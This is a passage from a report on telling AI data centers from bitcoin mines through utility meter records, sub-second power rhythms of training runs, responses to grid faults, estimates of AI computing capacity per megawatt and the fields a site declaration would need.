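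In July 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas proposed replacing the four summer peaks with twelve monthly ones, each measured over 30 minutes. Investigators could then look for cuts in power use all year. But if the total charge stayed the same, avoiding one peak would save only a third as much as it does now, so mines might keep running through some peaks when mining is profitable.

### Sites that break the pattern

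A mine on a fixed-price contract may show the same flat load as a training hall. Majumder cites a typical contract cost of about $30 per MWh for large Texas miners. If the contract also fixes the transmission charge and doesn't let the mine sell power back, the owner gains nothing by stopping when the market price reaches $500 per MWh. Contract terms may explain some of the differences between sites, but Majumder had no data on individual contracts. An investigator would need to see the contract before treating a flat load as a sign of AI.

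AI sites can also agree to curtail. Li mentions a test in which a cluster of 256 chips cut its power by about a quarter for three hours. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, reported that a state order requires an AI data center to reduce its load rapidly in grid emergencies. According to Butler (2026), in *ERCOT Operations*, ERCOT's curtailment programs are open to large loads of any type, and ERCOT is building a system to send curtailment instructions to some of them. Later versions of the system would cover sites with backup generation for at least half their load. When such a site switches to its generators, the grid meter shows a deep cut even though the servers are still running.

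ERCOT knows when it has ordered a cut, so the utility could exclude those hours and look only at ordinary hot afternoons and price spikes. This wouldn't identify an AI operator who ran generators voluntarily to avoid the transmission charge.

A data center that is still filling up could look like a mine on a monthly bill. In February 2025, energized data centers in the parts of ERCOT that Butler covered had approval for 2,805 MW, but their highest draw was 1,397 MW, or about 50%. If a new hall goes from 40 MW to 80 MW halfway through a month, its load factor is 0.75, which could also describe a mine that often shuts down. Hourly readings distinguish the two because the new hall's load steps up and stays there. However, they don't show what was installed, since a mine that adds machines also grows in steps.

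Sites that mix the two uses are the hardest to classify. Suppose one meter serves 60 MW of AI servers and 40 MW of mining machines. On a peak afternoon the total might fall from 100 MW to a little over 60 MW, and the drop would give a good estimate of the mining load. But if mining is very profitable that month, the machines stay on and the meter shows a flat 100 MW. A small group of mining machines would be hard to detect at any time, because a daily swing of 6% in the AI servers' load is nearly 4 MW, enough to hide a few megawatts of mining.

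### Separate meters for each building

Parshall notes that some large campuses have a single meter for several buildings. When a data center has several meters, outsiders may still see only the combined reading. UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London and the surrounding regions, adds up the readings from each such site and publishes the total.

A meter on each building at the mixed site would show the AI hall drawing a steady 60 MW and the mine drawing 40 MW except for sharp cuts on summer afternoons. The readings would also help date a conversion. The old mining hall's load would fall to zero when workers removed the machines, and the new AI hall's load would rise in steps as the tenant installed servers, even if the site's total barely moved. Some of these meters probably exist already, because a landlord that passes on electricity costs, as Core Scientific does, needs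 to know how much its tenant uses.

Separate meters wouldn't help if the mine had a fixed-price contract, since both buildings would then have flat loads. They also can't separate training from answering requests within an AI hall, where the same servers may do one this week and the other the next.

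## Can second-by-second measurements tell them apart?

The power draw of AI training rises and falls about once a second. A meter that averages over 15 minutes or an hour can't record this pattern, but a faster meter at the grid connection might.

### Why training makes power rise and fall

A training run repeats a short cycle, or iteration, many thousands of times. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, describe the steps:

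1. Each chip works on its own share of the training data and calculates how the model should change.
2. The chips exchange their results and combine them, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way.
3. Once all the chips have finished, the next iteration begins.

A chip draws nearly its maximum power while it calculates. While it exchanges data with the other chips, most of its circuits are unused, and its power can fall almost to the idle level. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of power supply, reports an 80% drop within milliseconds for an NVIDIA H100. All the chips pause together, so their drops add up.

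The drop for a whole site is smaller, partly because cooling and other equipment keep running. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) presents a widely used model of this pattern, in which power falls by about 30% in each exchange. At a 100 MW site, that would be a swing of roughly 30 MW.

Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, recorded a training run on racks of H100 chips. The power fluctuations were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, has since measured such fluctuations on the grid, taking readings 30 times a second at a 100 MW AI training site. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) analyzes these readings. In the summer of 2025, the site's current fluctuated at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz until July 22, when both fluctuations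 disappeared. Other fluctuations, at 1 to 7 Hz, came in bursts. The site's behavior changed every few days, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to changes in how the operator schedules and divides the work.

*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a review of 160 documents, reports that Dominion's engineers at first mistook a 0.4 Hz rhythm for a grid stability problem. Dominion's record is strong evidence that the rhythm can travel from the chips to the grid connection. But it comes from one site, and Dominion already knew that the site trained AI.

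### Why inference and mining should lack the rhythm

Inference servers that answer different users don't have to wait for one another. Requests constantly join and leave each server's workload, so its power draw fluctuates irregularly. The data center research group Uptime Institute states in *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) that inference does not create patterns like those of training.

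Some measurements support this. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, because the chips peaked together. Inference left about 21% unused, even though individual servers also had high peaks. This is good evidence that inference servers peak at different times, but it doesn't rule out a weaker shared rhythm.

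Each mining machine computes hashes by itself and doesn't need to stop and combine its results with its neighbors'. Random fluctuations in independent machines partly cancel out. If N similar machines fluctuate independently, their combined fluctuation grows with √N, rather than with N as it would if they fluctuated in sync.

Suppose a 100 MW mine has 30,000 machines of 3.3 kilowatts each, and each varies by 10%, or 330 watts:

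combined fluctuation ≈ 330 W × √30,000 ≈ 57 kilowatts

If the mining machines vary independently, the mine's total load fluctuates by about 0.06%. The 30 MW swing at an AI site of the same size would be about 500 times larger. The estimate fails if something makes the mining machines vary together, such as a controller that adjusts the whole site's power in regular steps.

| Use | Expected pattern within seconds | Basis |
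|---|---|---|
| Training | Shared rhythm, often near 1 Hz | Measured on chips, racks and a 100 MW site |
| Inference | Irregular fluctuations | Measured on servers, simulated for whole sites |
| Conventional cloud | Irregular fluctuations | Inferred from independent requests |
| Mining | Nearly flat | Inferred from independent machines |

### Tracking a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied whether an outside inspector could detect training without trusting the site's operator. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, they simulated the power use of a data center running one dominant job and eight smaller ones. The dominant job was either training or inference and had 90% of the peak computing power. The smaller jobs were always training or fine-tuning, so the detector had to pick out the large training run from jobs with similar but weaker repeating power patterns.

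Finding a rhythm at a fixed frequency is a standard problem, but the pace of a real training run drifts. All the chips wait for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow down every iteration for seconds or hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes:

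1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping segments of 16 seconds.
2. In each segment, measure the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The contrast of a frequency is the logarithm of its strength relative to the segment's median.
3. Choose one frequency in each segment so that together they form the best path. A path gains points for contrast and loses one point for each step of 0.0625 Hz between segments.
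4. Divide the path's total by the number of segments and compare the result with a threshold.

score = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ 36

A real rhythm scores high even if its frequency drifts, because the path can follow it. Noise may be strong at one frequency now and at another eight seconds later, but jumping between them lowers the score. In one example, an inference job scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the simulated sites without a large training run would exceed it.

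The method detected every training run when the pace drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady pace but only 23% at a drift of 0.4 Hz.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a site without a large training run would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. An inspector would need to combine many windows before accusing anyone. Kimpson and colleagues tested a way to do this over a whole day, and only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large run led to a false alarm. Concealing a run can make it harder to detect, but the most effective method they found required 93% more computing for the same training result, and they still detected 87% of those runs within a day.

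### How fast the meter must be

The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. With 20 readings a second, each averaged over a full second, detection was 32%, because a one-second average of a 1 Hz rhythm always contains one high phase and one low phase, so every reading comes out about the same.

The limit of two readings a second also depends on the simulated meter having no filter against fast signals. Without one, rhythms above 1 Hz appear in the readings as slower rhythms, which the method can still find. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

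Utilities' ordinary meters are far too slow to detect a 1 Hz rhythm. A 15-minute reading averages about 900 cycles, so even a 30 MW swing would change it by only about 10 kW. The next table compares these meters' readings with faster measurements, including two tests by other researchers that Kimpson and colleagues cite.

| Place of measurement | Readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a chip's power cable | About 10 million a second | 97% accuracy in separating training from inference and non-AI work |
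| Sensors and activity counters on the chip | 1 a second | 98% accuracy in identifying training |
| Site's power supply, simulated | 2 to 20 a second | Nearly all large training runs detected |
| Site's power supply, simulated | 1 a second | 33% of large training runs detected |
| Utility meter | 1 every 15 minutes | Too slow to record the rhythm |

On-chip sensors work at one reading a second because they also record activity and memory use. But both chip-level methods require access to the servers, and the operator controls the counters. A meter at the site's power supply doesn't require access to the servers or rely on the operator to report what they do.

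Some utilities already have fast enough equipment. Dominion used phasor measurement units, which record the grid's voltage and current, usually 30 or 60 times a second. ERCOT has also collected readings from these units at some Texas mines to study grid faults. Running the tracking method on those recordings would be an inexpensive way to check whether mines really lack the rhythm, but recordings of only a few seconds around a fault would be too short.

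A slower meter might sometimes be enough. One reading a second can represent a rhythm of up to 0.5 Hz, and the rhythm at the Dominion site was 0.4 Hz. But that is below the 0.5 to 1.5 Hz range that Kimpson and colleagues used for their simulated training runs, though within the range their method searched. Choukse and colleagues report that some jobs have pauses that come tens of seconds apart, which would be too slow for the method unless the inspector used longer segments.

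### What the test can't show

Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated power readings, because data center operators rarely release real ones. The training half of the simulation is plausible, since its settings come from published measurements of chips and data centers. The inference half is weaker, because they designed it themselves from the way inference software schedules requests and haven't compared it with measured power. If real inference is more regular than their model, the false-alarm rate would be higher than 1%.

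The test also detects a regular cycle, whatever the cause. In an appendix, Kimpson and colleagues gave broader versions of their detector five simulated loads that were not training a model. They included:

- a non-AI program with a repeating cycle;
- a power controller that switched back and forth;
- inference requests that arrived in regular waves.

The detectors classified all five as training at least 97% of the time. Real equipment can cause the same problem. A single A100 chip's power management produced a rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz, which includes the 0.4 Hz rhythm at the Dominion site. Across thousands of separate chips, these rhythms should largely cancel out, so they are unlikely to explain Dominion's record.

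Dominion also recorded a voltage dip that recurred every second at a data center that did not train AI. Such dips could make the site's current fluctuate at 1 Hz, which an inspector who looked only at current might mistake for training. Comparing voltage with power should help the inspector tell whether a disturbance started on the grid or in the servers.

None of the paper's tests involves a bitcoin mine, so the 96% figure is the method's accuracy at telling training from inference, not AI from mining. It would probably also do well at telling AI from mining, because a steady mining load contributes almost nothing at the frequencies the method searches.

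The method should also work at a mixed site such as Rockdale, for the same reason. A mine that draws a steady 40 MW raises the total, but it doesn't change the size of the regular power swings from the AI hall next door. In the simulations, the method still found training runs that had only a fifth of the peak computing power, with other AI jobs making up the rest. However, a detection wouldn't show how many of the site's megawatts were being used for training.

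### Smoothing that protects the grid

Data center operators have good reason to reduce these swings. Generators and long transmission lines tend to oscillate at certain natural frequencies. A load that fluctuates at one of these frequencies can amplify the oscillation and, in the worst case, damage a generator's shaft. Some utilities therefore limit these fluctuations. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, which owns utilities in the southeastern United States, allows a large load to fluctuate by no more than 10 MW at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 Hz. A 100 MW training site with a 30 MW swing would very likely exceed this limit.

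Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to smooth the load:

- **Extra calculations.** Software gives the chips unneeded work during the pauses, which keeps their power up. The version that they built slowed training by less than 5%, but the extra work wastes energy.
- **A minimum power setting.** NVIDIA's GB200 chips can hold their power above a floor of up to 90% of the rated maximum. In a simulation based on a real training run, this used 10.5% more energy. Because brief peaks can reach 110% of the rating, fluctuations of at least 20% of the rating can remain.
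- **Energy storage.** Batteries or capacitors in the racks charge during the pauses and discharge while the chips calculate. This wastes little energy but requires more equipment.

They recommend combining storage with one of the other two. Operators already use some of these methods. Oracle reports in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* that it chose software for quick deployment on its existing machines. It also says that NVIDIA's built-in smoothing has a service life of only one to two years, depending on use.

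Detection depends on how much of the swing remains after smoothing. When Kimpson and colleagues halved the rhythm's strength between the chips and the meter, they lost at most 2% of detections. When they removed 90% to 100% of the fluctuation around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. A site that smooths its load just enough to meet a 10 MW limit might still be easy to identify.

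Some operators smooth their power much more. On one very large training cluster, a software smoother removed the training pulses completely, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026). With the storage that *EasyRider* proposes, the 80% drop in a rack's power would reach the grid gradually, over tens of seconds. In second-by-second measurements, either site would look about as steady as a mine.

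A persistent rhythm of the right kind is good evidence of training, once an inspector has ruled out faulty equipment. An inspector who finds no rhythm learns little, because the site could be a mine, a cloud data center, an inference hall or a training hall with smoothing. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, where the rhythm is still present. That wouldn't help if extra calculations or a power floor had already smoothed the chips' own power draw.

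### How mines react to grid faults

Grid faults offer a second clue, even when the power record shows no rhythm from AI training. When lightning or a fallen tree causes a short circuit, the voltage drops for a fraction of a second. If the site disconnects or sharply cuts its power use in response, known as a ride-through failure, the change shows clearly in the record. The site's electrical equipment largely determines how its load responds.

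ERCOT has analyzed 32 events since January 2023 in which at least 100 MW of load disappeared after a fault. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 28 involved crypto mines and none involved a traditional data center. Mines made up much of the large computing load in Texas during those years, so these counts alone don't show that mines are more likely to drop load after a fault. Data centers elsewhere can cause equally large drops. After the July 2026 fault in Northern Virginia, data centers moved about 3,800 MW to backup power.

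*ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, by ERCOT engineer Gravois (2025), has the most detailed public figures on individual mines. Its tables identify sites only by letter but give each site's type, lowest voltage, and load before and after the fault. Nearly all the sites are crypto mines. Power lines carry electricity in three phases, and many faults affect only one. The cases below are a selection.

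| Mine | Date | Lowest voltage, as a share of normal | Share of load lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | May 31, 2024 | 40% on one phase | 21% |
| B | August 27, 2024 | 41%, fault on all three phases | 64% |
| E | April 6, 2024 | 36% on one phase | 78% |
| E | October 29, 2024 | 31% on one phase | 21% |
| F, G and H | April 6, 2024 | 80%, combined measure of the phases | 100% |
| I | April 6, 2024 | 80%, combined measure of the phases | 24% |
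| O | November 8, 2024 | 59% on one phase | 1% |

Mines F, G, H and I went through the same fault at the same measured voltage, but three lost all their load and the fourth lost a quarter. Mine E rode through a voltage dip in October much better than a shallower one in April. Gravois suggests that the sites have different electrical designs and protection systems that ERCOT can't see. Losses ranged from 1% to 100%, so the size of a drop gives very little evidence of whether a site is a mine.

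NERC published an incident review of these events in January 2026, after talking to the mines' owners and operators. Davies (2026) summarizes the review's background in *NERC Releases Incident Reports Highlighting Lessons Learned*. Grid operators had expected the mines to stay connected (Texas RE, *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions*). PJM (2026), the grid operator for Virginia and several other states, lists the review's main findings. In 26 events in Texas, the mines lost between 17% and 95% of their load. They disconnected within milliseconds, typically when the voltage fell to about 70% of normal. Mines usually have no backup generators or uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), the battery systems that keep servers running when the grid fails. They restart in several stages.

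### Do data centers react differently?

Data centers also vary widely in how much load they drop when the voltage dips. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a site in Virginia that dropped about 20% of its load when the voltage fell to 72% of normal for 67 milliseconds. A month and a half later, it dropped its entire load after a shallower dip, to 75% for 75 milliseconds. In Ireland, faults have disconnected between 16% and 52% of the connected data center load. A data center of about 200 MW in the western United States stayed connected when the voltage at its main switchboard fell by half.

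Recovery time isn't a much better clue. When two Texas mines reacted to the same fault in June 2025, one took five minutes to recover and the other two hours. In Virginia, much of the load returned within a minute of one event, within 15 to 20 minutes of another, and only hours after a third.

The UPS's response to voltage dips is more promising. Many data centers have a UPS that counts dips and switches to backup power only after a certain number. In Virginia in February 2025, most of the 1,800 MW of load that dropped off the grid did so after the third dip. A typical mine has no UPS that could do this, so a site that repeatedly drops off after the third dip is probably not an ordinary mine. The recovery may also help, because data centers that have started their generators generally can't reconnect until the generators have run for 20 to 30 minutes, while a mine may come back in steps as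 groups of machines restart.

Nobody has shown how accurate such a classification would be. Gravois's tables contain no AI data center, so we can only compare mines in Texas with data centers in other regions, where the grids and faults differ. Cheerla and Yogarathnam also note that a meter at the grid connection can't always distinguish a cut in computing from a switch to backup power. Even a perfect test would only show that a site has a UPS, which a web-hosting center needs as much as an AI data center does.

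Comparing a site with its own past is more useful for a suspected conversion. Mines F, G and H often lost their entire load during voltage dips. If one of them began to ride through similar dips, or to disconnect only after the third dip, something important inside would have changed. The site might have been converted, or the owner might have improved the protection settings of a working mine, as may have happened at mine E. New sites in Texas will also tend to react more alike as they comply with ERCOT's ride-through rule.

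The comparison requires suitable faults before and after the conversion, and an investigator can't schedule those. The area around mines F, G and H had seven such faults in ten months, which is enough to establish a pattern. A site on a more reliable part of the grid might have none during its whole conversion.

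## How wrong could an estimate of AI capacity be?

Someone who knows a site's power may want to estimate how much AI computing it could hold, for example to compare it with a limit in an international agreement. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates it by comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion, so a chip that can perform twice as many counts as two H100-equivalents.

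### The conversion formula

H100-equivalents = (site power × share used for AI) ÷ (cooling and loss factor × server power per H100-equivalent)

Epoch AI uses a similar formula in the other direction, to estimate a cluster's power from its chips. The terms are:

- Site power: what the site takes from the grid, preferably its peak draw.
- Share used for AI: the fraction of site power that goes to AI servers and their cooling. It is 0 for a mine and 1 for a fully converted site. Power records rarely show it.
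- Cooling and loss factor: the site's PUE at peak draw, or total power divided by the computers' power. Epoch AI estimates that 96 AI data centers have 19.6 GW of total capacity and 15.1 GW for computers, which gives a factor of 1.3.
- Server power per H100-equivalent: a server's maximum power divided by the number of H100-equivalents inside. NVIDIA's server with eight H100 chips has a rating of 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip.

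For a site that draws 100 MW and runs only H100 servers, the formula gives:

100,000 kW × 1 ÷ (1.3 × 1.275 kW) ≈ 60,000 H100-equivalents

If the site only mines bitcoin, the share is 0 and so is the result.

The estimate depends heavily on the figure used for server power. An H100 chip alone is rated at 700 watts, and an analyst who used that figure would estimate about 110,000 chips. That rating excludes the power used by processors, memory, fans and power conversion in each server.

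Cooling overhead matters less. Epoch AI puts it at 20% to 50%, which means 100 MW could power between 52,000 and 65,000 H100s. The gross and leased capacities in miners' contracts imply a slightly wider range, from about 10% to 50%. Epoch AI uses 40% for peak operation.

The formula also leaves out storage and the switches that connect the servers. Epoch AI adds about 14% for them, with a plausible range of 0 to 35%. Adding 14% would reduce the estimate from 60,000 chips to about 53,000.

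### Power per chip by generation

Newer chips do more computing per kilowatt. The table uses 100 MW and a factor of 1.3 for each of four generations of NVIDIA equipment.

| Equipment | Server power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents at 100 MW | With 14% for switches and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, eight-chip server | 1.28 kW | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| B200, eight-chip server | 0.79 kW | 97,000 | 85,000 |
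| GB200, 72-chip rack | 0.72 kW | 106,000 | 93,000 |
| Vera Rubin, 72-chip rack | 0.36 kW | 216,000 | 189,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, 10,000 H100-equivalents per 10 MW, is therefore about right for B200 servers. It overestimates the capacity of a site full of actual H100s by two thirds, and gives less than half the correct capacity for a Vera Rubin site.

The B200 row is easy to get wrong. The datasheet from NVIDIA (2026) gives a maximum power of 14.3 kW per server and two speeds for 8-bit work, 72 and 36 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). The higher speed applies only when the chips can skip part of the calculation because many of the numbers are zero. The H100 figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second doesn't depend on skipping, so it should be compared with 36 petaflops, which makes each B200 server equal to about 18 H100s. An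 analyst who used 72 would double the estimate of the site's capacity to about 194,000 H100-equivalents.

NVIDIA lists its current generation, Vera Rubin, at 17.5 petaflops per chip for 8-bit training, or 8.8 H100-equivalents. A rack of 72 chips is rated at 227 kW at its highest power setting.

The gain depends on how an H100-equivalent is defined, though. A Rubin chip performs 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about four times the H100's 989 trillion. By that measure the 100 MW site holds about 99,000 H100-equivalents, not 216,000. The difference could cause problems in practice, because a draft treaty that Parshall uses, from the nonprofit MIRI, defines its limit in 16-bit operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the choice of operation usually makes little difference, since most chips run about twice as fast when the numbers have half as many bits. Rubin is an exception,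 so the definition of any limit in H100-equivalents should include the type of operation.

Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents can also understate progress in inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI's Jason Li compares that growth with a 2.6-fold increase in 8-bit computing capacity. Two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore be able to answer very different numbers of requests.

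OpenAI's disclosed capacity is a useful check on the method. The company reported 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI interprets as power for the computers, excluding cooling. Allowing for the 14% used by switches and storage, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s. Epoch AI's estimate, which uses NVIDIA's sales to work out the mix of chips, falls within that range at 1.74 million, as does a separate estimate of 1.64 million based on OpenAI's cloud spending. The conversion therefore works reasonably well for a company whose power goes to AI and whose chips are roughly known, but a former bitcoin mine may meet neither condition.

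### Use and chip generation are separate errors

If an analyst knows only that a site draws 100 MW, then using the factor of 1.3, the site could hold anywhere from zero to 216,000 H100-equivalents. If the operator then confirms that all the power goes to AI, the lowest plausible figure rises to 60,000, but the highest is still 216,000, or 3.6 times as many.

Knowing which chips a site has isn't enough either, without knowing how much of the site is used for AI. An invoice for H100 servers would show what the AI halls contain, but not whether those halls take up the whole site or a tenth of it. If 60 MW goes to H100 servers and 40 MW to mining, the site's AI capacity is about 36,000 H100-equivalents.

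An operator can also replace old AI chips with new ones. If a site moved from H100 servers to Vera Rubin racks, its capacity would rise from 60,000 to 216,000 while its grid connection and peak draw stayed the same. The halls would need new cooling, but the site would still be an AI data center, so its entry in a register that recorded only use would not change.

Even a site with known chips can gain capacity within the same power limit. NVIDIA's specification for a 100 MW AI data center includes 40,000 Rubin chips, or about 354,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 216,000 in the table. Nearly all of the gap comes from NVIDIA's assumptions that the cooling factor is 1.1 and that software can make room for up to 40% more chips by shifting unused power between racks. The 40% is a projection for inference, which tends to use less power per rack than training. NVIDIA therefore suggests that a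 site could begin with training and add racks later, as more of its work becomes inference, without drawing more from the grid.

### Empty halls and unused capacity

Approved capacity is a poor starting point for estimating how many chips a site holds. In March 2026, ERCOT's approved sites were drawing 43% of the power they were approved for. A site with H100 servers and approval for 100 MW would hold about 60,000 chips if it drew the full amount, but about 26,000 if it drew 43%.

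A meter reading solves much of this problem if the analyst uses the peak. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. If a full 100 MW site averaged 70 MW, an analyst who used that average would calculate 42,000 chips when 60,000 were installed. Even the peak may be a little low, since servers rarely reach their rated maximum. Parshall cites measurements in which the heaviest jobs on H100 servers averaged at most 76% of the rated power.

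The capacity of a partly filled hall is harder to estimate. A hall with half its racks missing can draw the same power for weeks as a full hall with many idle chips. The idle chips could start work tomorrow, while the missing ones might take months to arrive. A sudden rise to a new peak would show that the chips were already installed, but a low peak doesn't prove that they're missing.

The next table starts from an analyst who sees approval for 100 MW, assumes a site full of H100s and writes down 60,000.

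| What the site really contains | H100-equivalents | Error in the estimate of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only mining machines | 0 | All of it is wrong |
| H100 servers, with 43% of approved power in use | 26,000 | 2.3 times too high |
| H100 servers in half the halls, the rest empty | 30,000 | 2 times too high |
| 60 MW of H100 servers and 40 MW of mining | 36,000 | 1.7 times too high |
| B200 servers throughout | 97,000 | 1.6 times too low |
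| Vera Rubin racks throughout | 216,000 | 3.6 times too low |
| Vera Rubin racks in NVIDIA's densest layout | 354,000 | 5.9 times too low |

Several of these errors can occur at once, and some cancel each other out. A site with Vera Rubin racks in a quarter of its halls would hold about 54,000 H100-equivalents, so the estimate of 60,000 would be nearly right by accident.

### Mines counted as AI across the country

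Each gigawatt of mining wrongly counted as AI adds about 600,000 H100-equivalents to the estimate under the H100 assumptions, and nearly 1.1 million under the GB200 assumptions. The same gigawatt causes a larger error with each generation of chips.

EIA's February 2024 count of Bitcoin mines gives an idea of how large the error could be. Its total of 10,275 MW is about half the power capacity of the 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers. EIA had both a location and a capacity for only 52 of its 137 mines, so even a careful analyst would struggle to remove all the others from a list of large power users.

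Nobody has measured how many Bitcoin mines would be mistaken for AI sites in a count based on power. The 10% and 50% shares below are illustrative.

To judge the size of the error, we need a current total. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports a July 2026 Epoch AI estimate that more than 60 large sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. That implies a world total of about 44 million. Epoch AI's May estimate of about 20 million probably describes the end of 2025. At growth of about 3.3 times a year, that total would have reached roughly 40 million by July, so the two estimates are fairly consistent.

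Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022. This suggests a US total of about 32 million H100-equivalents in July.

| Share of federal mine capacity counted as AI | Power | False capacity, H100 assumptions | False capacity, GB200 assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,028 MW | 620,000 (about 2% of the US total) | 1.1 million (about 3%) |
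| 50% | 5,138 MW | 3.1 million (about 10%) | 5.5 million (about 17%) |

At 10%, the error is smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of this kind. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI alone spans nearly a million, from 1.25 to 2.19 million. At 50%, the false capacity would exceed all of OpenAI's estimated computing capacity at the end of 2025. If the analyst assumed Vera Rubin racks, the false capacity would reach 11 million, more than a third of the US total.

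These figures use the mines' maximum power, as an analyst with connection files would. If the mines used 80% of that power on average, as EIA assumed, an analyst working from energy bills would get an error about a fifth smaller.

Counting mines as AI doesn't affect the world total of 44 million in the same way, because Epoch AI estimates that total mainly from chip sales. Bitcoin miners don't buy AI chips for mining, so their machines aren't included. This makes sales a good check on a count based on power records. If the count implies much more AI computing than manufacturers have sold, it must include something other than AI or assume chips that are too new. But sales figures can't show which sites were miscounted, and some chips that manufacturers have delivered haven't been installed in a data center yet.

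### AI sites still listed as mines

The opposite error occurs when an analyst excludes a converted site, and all of its AI chips, because it is still listed as a mine. This error is likely to be larger per megawatt, because most conversions are recent and tenants tend to install recent chips. Leaving out 1 GW of sites with GB200 racks would miss about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while counting 1 GW of mines as H100 sites would add 600,000 false ones.

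Core Scientific, Riot and Hyperscale Data had reported about 510 MW of AI capacity in service at their converted mines by late 2026. This is power for computers, so the cooling factor doesn't apply. After subtracting 14% for switches and storage, the remaining power would support roughly 350,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s, or 620,000 if they were all GB200s. AMD's chips at Rockdale would change these estimates slightly.

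The three companies will have about 2,270 MW once all their signed leases are in service. That would support about 2.7 million H100-equivalents with GB200 racks, or about 5.6 million with Vera Rubin racks. An analyst still relying on the 2024 list could miss most of this capacity, though it would be a smaller share of the US total by then because that total is also growing quickly.

Other public lists can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. Converted mines that nobody has reclassified could account for some of the rest.

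The two errors can also cancel out in a national total. Suppose a national list counts a 300 MW mine as an H100 site and a 300 MW H100 site as a mine. The total would be correct, but an inspector who followed the list would visit the mine and miss the 180,000 AI chips at the other site.

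## What would a declaration need to add, and how could it be checked?

A utility knows where a former bitcoin mine is and how much power it draws, but it often doesn't know which machines are inside, who owns them or when they arrived. The site's owner and tenants know all of this and could report it in a declaration, a statement to a public authority about the site's equipment, capacity and use.

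### What each field would settle

The table shows how a half-converted site with a 100 MW grid connection might fill in such a form. Hall A still mines bitcoin, and Hall B holds AI servers.

| Field | Example entry | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Megawatts by use, for each building | Hall A: 40 MW mining. Hall B: 60 MW AI | How much of the connection serves AI? |
| Energized capacity and critical IT load | Hall B: 60 MW energized, 46 MW for computers | Is the hall live, and how much power reaches the computers? |
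| Number and model of accelerators | 36,000 NVIDIA H100s in 4,500 servers | How much AI computing can the site do? |
| Number and model of other computers | 7,200 mining machines, no cloud servers | Is the rest of the site a mine or a cloud data center? |
| Network between the servers | One cluster, 400 Gbit/s | Could all the chips easily work on one training run? |
| Site owner, chip owner and main user | Three company names | Who can answer further questions? |
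| Dates of installation, energizing and removal | Hall B energized March 3, 2026 | Is the entry still current? |

The first field needs a fixed list of answers, because operators who describe their services in their own words, as in Norway, can be vague. The simplest rule is to classify power by the machines that receive it: mining machines, ordinary servers, accelerators or none yet.

Asking for the exact model of each machine removes the largest error in estimates of AI capacity, because 100 MW of AI servers can equal 60,000 or 216,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the generation. Broad hardware categories are not enough because they can include both AI servers and bitcoin mining machines. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill on disclosure by developers, lists application-specific integrated circuits among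 the hardware of an AI data center, but bitcoin mining machines use them too.

If the network field lists a slow network, a large training run is less likely but not ruled out. Servers in a modern training cluster exchange data at 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) or more. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models newer methods that need far less communication, and estimates that training over ordinary 100-megabit internet links would cost only about three times as much.

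#### The smallest useful set

A declaration needs only four entries to distinguish mining, cloud and AI: the building, the model of each kind of machine in it, the number installed and the date of the count. An analyst can estimate the megawatts by multiplying the number of machines by their rated power. The other fields make the declaration easier to check and show whom to ask about it.

This set of declared items identifies AI capacity, not AI use, since accelerators can also run weather models and other scientific programs. It works well for cloud data centers that have a few accelerators. For example, the operator can report 200 accelerators among 5,000 ordinary servers, and nobody has to decide whether the building counts as "AI".

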